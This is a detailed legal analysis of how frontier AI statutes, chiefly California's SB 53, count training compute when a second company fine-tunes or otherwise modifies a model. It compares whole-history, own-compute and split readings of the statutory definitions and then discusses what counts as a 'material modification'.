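# How Frontier AI Laws Count the Computing Power Used in Fine-Tuning and Other "Material Modifications"

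## Why laws count training compute, and why later training complicates the count

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and part of the European Union's AI Act has a similar aim. All four define the models they cover wholly or partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three American statutes set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count those used in later changes to a model as well as in its original training. Companies often modify models that other companies built, and the statutes don't make clear whose operations count in those cases.

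### How a large model is made

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which the model repeatedly takes in data and its parameters change in response. Whoever has a copy of the finished parameters can run the model and, with the right equipment, resume training where the last trainer stopped. When a developer publishes the parameters (an "open-weight" release), almost anyone can get a copy.

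In the original training run, which engineers call pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge and varied collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a passage on almost any subject, but it follows instructions poorly.

Further training usually follows the original run, often in several rounds and in varying order. Continued pre-training applies the original method to new material, such as a large body of medical writing or text in a language that the original data included little of. Fine-tuning is further training on usually narrower data. For example, a developer might gather a few thousand questions with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Mathematics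 problems with known answers and programs that must pass a test are easy to score, and developers have relied on them to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Distillation is different because it normally produces a second model. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that the student can rival the teacher while using far less compute in its own training. Because the student need not start from the teacher's parameters, it is debatable whether the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total.

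### The size of 10^26

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is a running total of these operations, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres when they wrote, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, one chip would take roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand chips would take about a year. Real training runs take longer because chips run below their rated speed, though newer chips shorten the time. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of a run of that size at more than $100 million at 2024 prices.

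Developers get closer to a fixed compute threshold as their training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If that pace holds, a developer would go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about twenty months.

### Why legislators chose compute, and what critics object to

The 10^26 figure entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (since revoked). The order instructed the Department of Commerce to define technical criteria for the most advanced models and used 10^26 operations as the threshold until it did.

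Training compute is a practical measure for lawmakers to use. A developer can estimate it from the training plan, before there is a model to test. Cloud providers and other outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks spending, so a high threshold exempts small firms. And it is somewhat related to what a model can do. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in how a model's prediction errors fall as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. California's legislators evidently valued the same qualities. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

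Most critics accept that training compute is a convenient measure but dispute its link to capability. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* likens the thresholds to standard weights and measures, which help the state make sense of a messy activity. *Legal Considerations* warns that the thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. It adds that better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more models with that ability over time. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* raises three objections. Compute improves capability more in some uses than in others, and reasoning training is especially productive. Developers also use a lot of compute outside the usual training stages, for example on distillation. And a model's abilities in use depend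 on the tools around it, such as web search or code execution.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They recommend using compute only as a first filter and basing the precautions a developer must take on tests of the model itself. SB 53 is close to that design, since crossing its compute threshold triggers mostly reporting and planning, which somewhat weakens the general objection. This is less of an answer to Epoch AI's first complaint, which concerns the later stages of training that the American statutes count.

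Heim and Koessler gave legislators the opposite advice about those later stages. They wanted the count to stop at the original training run, for three reasons. The scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, and no comparable evidence supports using a cumulative total. Fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often at companies that had no part in the original run, so constantly re-measuring compute would be impractical.

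The second reason fits models from 2024 and earlier, but large-scale reinforcement learning has since weakened it. Even for those earlier models, the same paper cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A legislator could fairly conclude that a law that ignored later training would ignore much of what makes a model capable. The third reason has held up better. Compute is easy to measure for a company that ran all of the training, though much harder for one that took over a model partway through.

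### The laws and what they require

Three of the four laws below, all American state statutes, use nearly the same definitions. They define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as, roughly, a person who trains one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the three states' thresholds as materially identical.

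| Law | Compute line | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Final amended version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits due from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption of "systemic risk" | European Commission able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |

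(Latham & Watkins date the Illinois signing to 7 July; Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 6 July.) The European threshold differs from the others because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Several bills in Congress would require audits or testing before release, but none had become law as of Tam's November 2026 survey, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom published recommendations that same month for a stricter Californian regime, with independent testing and a state power to order a dangerous model shut down.

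California places two levels of duties on the companies its law covers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

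The second set of duties applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review that framework every year. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from its own internal use of the models, by default every three months. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

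California's law imposes civil penalties only on large frontier developers, so a small company that crosses the compute threshold takes on duties but faces no such penalties for breaching them. The revenue test for large developers counts all revenue, whatever its source. A major bank or airline that became a frontier developer would therefore immediately count as a large one, even if little of its business involved AI.

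New York and Illinois are somewhat stricter than California. In New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers have less time to report incidents, 72 hours, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the New York act, unlike SB 53, exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research. Illinois has the same reporting deadline and maximum penalty, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does. Under the European act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks,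 keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

### Which models are above the line

There is no authoritative list of models above 10^26. When SB 53 became law in the autumn of 2025, few companies had publicly disclosed passing that mark, according to Mondaq's *California’s New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*. Training compute is still largely undisclosed for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not release the parameters. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include a compute figure.

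Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, works from a developer's technical details where it can. Where a developer has released too little, Epoch infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, on the reasoning that a model which performs like others of known size probably took a similar amount of training. This method is sensible for counting models across an industry but unreliable for deciding whether a particular model used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It also relies on a link between compute and capability that critics say is weakening. Because training compute has been growing fourfold a year, the largest developers' flagship models probably now exceed 10^26 operations, some of them comfortably, but this is extrapolated from the trend rather than measured for any one model.

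The gap in disclosure is awkward for original developers' critics and regulators. It can be worse for a company that builds on someone else's model, because its own legal position may depend on the missing figure. Curl gives the example of Alibaba, which did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, its widely used family of open-weight models. A company that fine-tunes Qwen can measure exactly how much compute it added and still not know the total.

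*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as implementation begins. That choice is least settled when a second company trains a model further. Suppose company A trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the parameters. Company B then spends another 10^24 operations fine-tuning it, which is less than 1 percent of A's total and a hundredth of the legal threshold of 10^26. Training B's version took more than 10^26 operations in total, but B performed almost none of them. Does B now have to give California a transparency report, or a full safety framework if its revenue is high enough?

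Or suppose that A stopped at 8 × 10^25 operations and B added 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Only their combined total exceeds the threshold. Is the result a frontier model, and if so, which company is its frontier developer?

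## Whose compute counts: the wording of the California definition

Whether company B has duties in either example depends on two definitions that California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added to the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer, and section 22757.11(i) defines a frontier model. The law's duties fall on developers, so (h) determines who has them, but it relies on (i) for how to measure compute.

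### The two definitions

Under paragraph (i)(1), a foundation model is a frontier model if the "quantity of computing power" used to train it exceeds 10^26 operations. The paragraph does not mention who did the training.

Under paragraph (i)(2), that quantity must cover the computing used in "the original training run". It must also cover later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The statute follows that list directly with the words "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and those eight words cause much of the trouble.

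Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". Because intending to use that much computing power is enough, a developer can come under the law early in a training run, before the run has used 10^26 operations.

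This wording works well when one company does all the training. Suppose A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Paragraph (i)(2) counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and A is a frontier developer. A cannot keep its model under the threshold by arguing that "training" means only the original run. The wording is harder to apply when someone other than A does the reinforcement learning.

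### Three readings and four cases

Let C(p) be the compute that one person, p, has used to train a model. Let T be the sum of C(p) over everyone who has trained the model, up to and including the version in question. If only companies A and B have trained it, T = C(A) + C(B). The definitions can be read in three ways, which differ in where they use T and where they use C(p).

| Reading | The version is a frontier model if | p is a frontier developer if |
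|---|---|---|
| Whole-history | T > 10^26 | T > 10^26 and p trained that version |
| Own-compute | C(p) > 10^26 | C(p) > 10^26 |
| Split | T > 10^26 | C(p) > 10^26 |

(For an unfinished run, read "has spent or intends to spend".)

The whole-history reading attributes all the compute ever used on a model to whoever modifies it. Its best support is that (i)(2) requires the count to include the original training run, with no exception for a run someone else carried out, and that (h) adopts the specifications in (i).

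On the own-compute reading, only the compute a developer itself used counts, both in deciding whether the model is a frontier model and in deciding whether the developer is a frontier developer. Supporters can point to the single actor in each definition, "the developer" who applies the modifications in (i)(2) and "the person" who has used the compute in (h).

The split reading follows the wording of each definition separately. Under it, all the compute used to train a model counts toward whether it is a frontier model, because that definition doesn't mention who did the training. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute a particular person used, so only that person's compute counts.

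Here is how the readings come out in four cases.

| Case | T for the final version | Frontier developers: whole-history | Frontier developers: own-compute | Frontier developers: split | Is the final version a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A spends 2 × 10^26; B adds 10^22 | 2.0001 × 10^26 | A and B | A | A | Yes, except on own-compute |
| 2. A spends 8 × 10^25; B adds 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | B | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, except on own-compute |
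| 3. A spends 5 × 10^25; B adds 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | B | B | B | Yes |
| 4. A spends 2 × 10^26, then adds 5 × 10^25 itself | 2.5 × 10^26 | A | A | A | Yes |

In case 1, B uses one twenty-thousandth as much training compute as A. A single Nvidia A100 could do B's share in about a year at the rated speed that Heim and Koessler give. Only the whole-history reading makes B a frontier developer, and it would do the same for anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the compute threshold, unless the change is too small to be a "material" modification.

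In Case 2, by contrast, the finished model has had more than 10^26 operations of training, but neither company did enough of it to be the frontier developer under the own-compute or split reading. Under the whole-history reading, B is the frontier developer.

Cases 3 and 4 have the same result on every reading. In general, the dispute affects B only when B's own compute is at or below 10^26 and the total is above 10^26.

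The last two readings always agree about who *becomes* a frontier developer, since nobody's own compute can exceed the total. They can still lead to different duties. Suppose that B in case 2 had already trained a separate model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so that it was a frontier developer before it touched A's model. On the split reading, the version that B built from A's model is a new frontier model and needs its own transparency report. On the own-compute reading it isn't one. (If A's model had been over the line to begin with, B might owe a report either way. The duty extends to a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", which need not be B's own.)

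### Who "has used" the compute

Subdivision (h) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the whole-history reading. In ordinary English, a company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it for a week has benefited from the compute another company used to train it two years earlier, but has not itself used that compute. The Legislature could have stopped after "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", but it added a condition about what "the person" used.

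Under the whole-history reading, the extra condition adds little, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically meet it. California courts try to avoid interpretations that make some of a statute's words redundant, a rule the state's Supreme Court repeated unanimously in *White v. County of Sacramento* (Bird, 1982).

That argument is weaker than it looks. A company that has just started a training run does not yet have a model above 10^26, and "intends to use" brings it under the law. A supporter of the whole-history reading could say that the whole condition is about timing, with "has used" covering finished runs and "intends to use" covering unfinished ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the drafters referred to the compute a person uses rather than the compute "used to train the model".

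The supporter's better reply relies on subdivision (h)'s reference to subdivision (i). Under (h), a person must have used enough compute to meet the "technical specifications" in (i), and (i)(2) requires the count to include the original training run. The supporter can argue that (i)(2) therefore gives "used" a special legal meaning, under which B has used A's compute even though B never ran A's chips.

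How far the reply succeeds depends on what the technical specifications are. They might be only the figure of 10^26, or they might also include the counting rule in (i)(2). But that rule lists the *stages* of training that count, and it can be applied to one person's computing power by adding up what that person used for original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and checking whether the total passes 10^26. The whole-history reading works only if the reference to the specifications also means that B's total includes training B did not do.

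In defining a large frontier developer, subdivision (j) counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates". Subdivision (h) has no similar wording for compute, which supports counting each person's compute separately. Under that reading, two sister companies could each use 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model without either crossing the 10^26 threshold, a result the Legislature probably did not intend.

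The wording also matters to original developers. In case 2, A began the training that B later carried past the threshold, so A arguably "initiated the training of" a frontier model. If every participant were responsible for all the compute, A could acquire legal duties because of a stranger's work, perhaps years after publishing its model. A supporter of the whole-history reading can avoid this by treating each version as a separate model, as the formulas above do. The requirement that A itself used, or intended to use, the compute protects A more directly.

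In its annual review under the law, the Department of Technology must consider how to keep the term "frontier developer" applying to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". The Legislature evidently thought that a person could develop a frontier model without being at the frontier, which describes B in case 1 fairly well. This could equally mean that the present definition already excludes such people or that it includes them and may need narrowing.

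### Which developer, and whose preceding model

Subdivision (h) therefore suggests that only a person's own compute counts when deciding whether they are a frontier developer. That reading also requires the *model's* count to exclude other people's compute, and paragraph (i)(2) is relevant to whether it does.

The Legislature defined "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "developer" alone. It can hardly have meant either defined term in (i)(2), because whether someone is a frontier developer depends on whether there is a frontier model, and (i)(2) is there to determine that. So "the developer" must have its everyday meaning of whoever is developing the model.

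When two companies are involved, "the developer" could mean A, so that the clause covers only A's later work on its own model. It could also mean B, the company whose position is in doubt, or each company in turn, for the modifications it made. The singular "the developer" fits one company better than several, but a drafter who had only one company in mind would have used the same wording.

The phrase "a preceding foundation model" is more informative, because it naturally reads as including a model that someone else built. The drafters wrote "a" rather than "its", although they used possessives freely elsewhere in the act, as in "its frontier models" and "its own frontier AI framework". They also chose "foundation model" over "frontier model", so the starting point can be a model below the threshold.

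If the preceding model can be A's, then "the original training run" is presumably A's run, and (i)(2) requires the count to include it. This is a problem for the own-compute reading. Its supporters have to say that the original run counts only if the developer carried it out, but the sentence contains no such limit unless "the developer applies" can be read to limit "the original training run" as well.

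### How far back "the developer applies" reaches

Lawyers use two rules of thumb, called canons, to interpret a qualifying phrase that follows a list. Under the last-antecedent canon, the phrase limits only the nearest item, while under the series-qualifier canon, it limits every item, provided the items are parallel. The two canons often conflict. LawProse's *Last Antecedent Canon vs Series Qualifier Canon* discusses *Lockhart v. United States*, a 2016 case in which the US Supreme Court majority applied the first canon and the dissenters applied the second to the same list of three crimes.

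*White* is a leading California authority on the last-antecedent canon. A deputy sheriff sought an administrative appeal after losing a detective's post and its 5 percent special pay. The statute gave officers an appeal against punitive action, which included "dismissal, demotion, suspension, reduction in salary, written reprimand, or transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" limited every item and that it had moved him for poor performance, not to punish him. The court held that the phrase limited only "transfer". It noted that the phrase had no comma before it, and that a comma would have been evidence that the limit applied to the whole list.

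There is no comma before "the developer applies" in (i)(2) either. Strictly applied, the last-antecedent canon attaches those words only to "other material modifications". The count would then include the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by anyone, and other material modifications by "the developer" alone. This is close to T because it includes nearly everything. But it would be an odd rule, since there is no obvious reason to count a third party's fine-tuning but not its continued pre-training.

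California law has exceptions that can avoid such results. Bird recognized one where the qualifying phrase applies as much to the earlier words as to the last one, in which case it limits them all. This exception has much the same effect as the series-qualifier canon. Another applies where the sense of the whole act requires a broader reading. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a series on California lawmaking, the last-antecedent canon itself gives way when "common sense" ties the phrase to more distant words.

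The California Court of Appeal applied the exception for equally suitable words in *In re K.B.* (2024). A minor on probation could have his records sealed if there were no new findings of "wardship or conviction for a felony offense" or for certain misdemeanors. He had since admitted an infraction, which is less serious than a felony or misdemeanor. Prosecutors argued that the words about offenses limited only "conviction", so any new wardship finding disqualified him. The court held that those words limited "wardship" too. It noted that "wardship" and "conviction" were parallel singular nouns and that the prosecutors' reading would treat children more harshly than adults for the same infraction.

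The same reasoning works well for the later stages of training in (i)(2). A developer can apply fine-tuning to an existing model just as it can apply any other modification, and the word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves kinds of modification. The phrase "the developer applies" therefore probably limits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as "other material modifications."

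The phrase is much harder to apply to the original run, because no preceding model exists at that point. The drafters also repeated the word "for" (computing "for the original training run and for any subsequent" changes), which separates the original run from the list that follows. The series-qualifier canon doesn't overcome these obstacles. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, quoted the US Supreme Court's requirement of a "straightforward, parallel construction" and refused to apply the adjective "fundamental" to a second phrase with a different structure. Its decision doesn't bind California courts on California law, but the two halves of (i)(2) would probably fail the same test.

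So neither canon produces the own-compute reading. Both leave A's original run in the count for B's version of the model.

The series-qualifier reading also has an odd consequence when three companies are involved. Suppose A spends 9 × 10^25 operations, B adds 1.5 × 10^25, and C adds 10^24. B's version totals 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. If "the developer" of the next version is C, and only C's modifications count alongside the original run, C's version totals 9.1 × 10^25, so more training would have turned a frontier model back into an ordinary one. A court would want to avoid that, and the simplest way is to read "the developer" as whichever developer made each modification, which makes the model's count T.

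On wording alone, the split reading fits best. It applies (i) to the model's compute and (h) to the person's, without adding or ignoring any words. Its weak point is case 2, where everyone's compute is counted and the model qualifies as a frontier model, but nobody is responsible for it. A supporter of the whole-history reading can fairly ask why the Legislature would count A's compute if B then escapes responsibility. The example of a company that is already a frontier developer partly answers this, but probably no legislator had that answer in mind.

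A court would also be wary of relying too heavily on the canons. Jenkins (2022), in *Yahoo Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA*, wrote for the California Supreme Court that the last-antecedent canon works most readily when a qualifier directly follows a list. The insurance policy in that case covered publication "of material that violates a person's right of privacy". The qualifier could attach to "material" or to the whole phrase before it, and the canon could not settle which, because both came immediately before the qualifier. Paragraph (i)(2) does have a list, so the canon applies more readily there, but a lawyer could still treat the whole list as a single phrase, which would raise the same problem.

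Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, agrees with US Supreme Court Justice Alito that his colleagues had used the series-qualifier canon too much like a rule.

When a statute's grammar allows two reasonable readings, California courts look beyond the sentence itself. *Ambiguity Times Three* (Raphael 2025), an article by a Court of Appeal justice, describes a close parallel. In *Naranjo v. Spectrum Security Services*, the California Supreme Court had to decide what the words "knowing and intentional" modified in a labor statute. The sentence was unclear, so the court consulted neighboring provisions and the legislative history. In *People v. Reynoza*, the history did not settle the meaning either, and the court, as a last resort, resolved the doubt in favor of the criminal defendant. It is not clear that a company could rely on the same rule under SB 53, whose penalties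 are civil.

The neighboring provisions of SB 53 do little to settle whose compute counts. One requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which may favor wider coverage. However, the Legislature's findings describe two purposes, to track serious risks from the most advanced systems and to do so "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Another finding is that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", which suggests that the Legislature did not think it was regulating them yet. B in case 1 doesn't fit neatly with either purpose, since it may be a very small company with a model at the frontier.

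### How practitioners paraphrase the clause

Law firms and policy groups have mostly summarized the definition without mentioning the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as including "cumulative compute" from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, but does not specify whether the compute accumulates for the model or for the developer. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Spanish-language news report that draws on material from the Wharton School, likewise refers to accumulated computing capacity, including capacity used in later modifications.

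Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) follows the statute more closely, repeating the list almost word for word except at the end. The statute refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", while Orrick's version refers to modifications "applied to the model". This is easier to read, but it omits both of the phrases on which the dispute over (i)(2) depends. As a result, Orrick's version plainly counts everyone's compute.

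*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, simplifies (h) instead. It describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations, and omits the condition about what the person "has used, or intends to use". A company in B's position that read only this alert and Orrick's summary could easily conclude that any fine-tuning of a model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer.

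These summaries are weak evidence for the whole-history reading. They introduce a new law in a few pages, mainly for companies that train their own models, and none of the definitions quoted here separates A's compute from B's. They do suggest that readers naturally think of training compute as belonging to a model, which is also how the split reading treats it in (i).

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the question, and no state agency appears to have published guidance on it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces the statutory definitions and the department's duty to review them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* entry. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators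 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the developer definition by regulation and replaced it with the department's annual report. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that any change to the definitions now has to go through the Legislature.

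## Which changes count: the meaning of "material modifications"

Paragraph (i)(2) also leaves open which kinds of work on a model count. It lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), does not define "material" or "modification".

The drafters used "material" and "materially" throughout the act, for risks, false statements and a model's contribution to harm, each time in the ordinary legal sense of separating what matters from what doesn't. One could judge whether a change to a model matters by how much compute it took, how far the parameters moved, or how differently the model behaves afterwards. These measures can give different answers, because a round of fine-tuning that uses little compute may remove a model's refusals, while a round of reinforcement learning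 that uses much more may achieve very little.

### Does all fine-tuning count?

The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material modifications. This could mean either that they always count or that they count only when they are material.

Paragraph (i)(2) leaves it unclear whether all fine-tuning counts, because fine-tuning is always a modification but not always a material one. The same problem can arise in a supply contract. A contract for "apples, pears or other fruit" covers every apple, because every apple is a fruit. But if the contract says "apples, pears or other fresh fruit", it is less clear that every apple qualifies, and a buyer who received rotten ones would have good reason to complain.

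The grammar therefore allows a reading in which each round of fine-tuning counts only if it is material, but the rest of the provision makes that reading unlikely. The drafters wrote "any subsequent fine-tuning", and "any" normally includes small rounds. They would also have had little reason to name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning if each round still had to pass the same test as other modifications.

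The law can also cover a developer before a training run is finished, which makes importance hard to use as a test. A developer planning a run knows roughly how much compute it will take, but often can't tell beforehand whether the result will be important. The better reading is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning always count, and that "material" limits only the changes the list doesn't name.

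The choice hardly affects the total. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model a hundred times, using 10^22 operations each time. Those rounds add up to 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of the threshold. Leaving them out changes the model's status only if the rest of its training took between 9.9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

The exception is a change that used a lot of compute and had little effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations, then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning that barely improves it, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. If a change counted only when its effects were material, the developer could argue that the reinforcement learning doesn't count and that the model is below the threshold. That would be odd, because the statute uses compute so that nobody has to measure capability first.

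Whether a modification is material matters much more on the whole-history reading, which adds the compute everyone has used on a model to the total of whoever modifies it. Fine-tuning a published frontier model for about nine hours on one A100 chip takes roughly 10^19 operations at the chip's rated speed. If all fine-tuning counts, a hobbyist who did this would have trained a new version with a total above 10^26 operations and would become a frontier developer.

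A supporter of the whole-history reading could avoid this by arguing that a version without any material change is still the original developer's model, so the hobbyist has trained nothing new. This is sensible, but the text gives it little support. "Material" appears in the rule for counting compute, whereas the definition of a frontier developer depends on whether a person "has trained" a model. The argument also requires testing whether fine-tuning is material, which the word "any" seems to rule out. The own-compute and split readings don't need this argument, because 10^19 operations are far below the threshold on their own.

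### Changes that the list does not name

Courts apply two more canons to general words that follow a list. Under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), the general words cover only things similar to the listed items. Under *noscitur a sociis* ("known by its associates"), an unclear word takes its meaning from the words around it. Section 3534 of California's Civil Code states the underlying idea: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general."

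In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), would-be tenants sued a landlord who accepted only people earning at least three times the rent, relying on a civil rights statute that listed traits such as sex, race and religion. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly under *ejusdem generis*, because the listed traits were personal and income was economic. In *Moore v. California State Board of Accountancy* (1992), a dispute over who may use the title "accountant", the same court described *noscitur a sociis*, under which courts read an item in a list narrowly if a broad meaning would make the other items redundant or make that item markedly unlike them.

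To apply these canons, a court must decide what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have in common. Both start from an existing model and adjust its parameters by training. SB 53 itself defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "that is adjusted through training". A court would therefore probably limit "other material modifications" to further training, or at least to changes in the parameters.

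Continued pre-training easily qualifies, and it can use far more compute than fine-tuning.

Compute is harder to count when an engineer merges two related models, for example by averaging their parameters. Merging changes the parameters without any training and adds very little compute, so the difficulty is how to count the compute already used on the two models. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and companies B and C each fine-tune their own copy with 6 × 10^24. Each copy has a total of 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If company D merges the two copies and the count includes A's run once and both rounds of fine-tuning, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

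Because paragraph (i)(2) refers to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, D could argue that only one copy's history counts. Under California's codes, however, the singular generally includes the plural. Even if the merged model is a frontier model, D has a good argument that D never "trained" it.

Compression covers several techniques. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, so that the model needs less memory. It changes the parameters, but usually without training, and it is meant to leave the model's behavior as it was. It fits poorly with the listed items and adds almost no compute. Pruning removes parameters, and engineers often retrain the model afterwards to recover lost performance. That retraining counts as fine-tuning. (Distillation can also yield a smaller model, and New York's act originally had a separate clause for it, since removed.)

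A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It can change the model's behavior considerably without changing its parameters. Developers distinguish prompting from training. xAI (2025), for example, lists safety training, system prompts and filters as separate safeguards for its Grok models.

Added tools, such as web search, are also outside the list. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If connecting a model to other software were already a modification, the last phrase would be unnecessary.

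Extra computation at the time of use is the clearest exclusion. A reasoning model may do better on a problem if it can work for longer, but (i)(1) counts only the computing power used to train the model. Because the act is to be construed liberally, a court might read "modifications" broadly, but it couldn't easily treat computation that runs after training as training compute.

These exclusions matter to the many businesses that build products on other companies' models. A business that only writes prompts and connects tools has not trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer even under the whole-history reading.

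### Similar phrases with different jobs

SB 53 uses similar language for two other purposes, and AB 2013, an earlier California law on training data, uses a different phrase.

| Phrase | What has changed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "Other material modifications" (SB 53) | A foundation model | The compute used for the change counts toward 10^26 |
| "Substantially modified version" (SB 53) | A frontier model | A frontier developer that deploys it must publish a transparency report |
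| "Material modification" (SB 53) | A large frontier developer's safety framework | The developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days |
| "Substantial modification" (AB 2013) | A generative AI system or service | The developer must post documentation about its training data |

California courts normally presume that the Legislature meant different things when it used materially different words on the same subject, as the state's Supreme Court said in *People v. Trevino* (2001). That presumption suggests that a "substantially modified" model has changed more than one with a "material" modification. This reading would be workable, because a developer could add the computing power used in each small round of fine-tuning to its total without publishing a new report every time.

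AB 2013 weakens the inference. As reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110*, it defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The definition therefore uses "materially" to explain "substantial". Legislators had access to the phrase when they considered SB 53, since the bill's official digest describes AB 2013 and mentions "a substantial modification". They did not copy the definition, but they may well have regarded "material" and "substantial" as synonyms.

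The opposite presumption, that the same words carry the same meaning, does not help either. A "material modification" of a safety framework is a change to a policy document, so it makes no sense to ask whether it resembles reinforcement learning.

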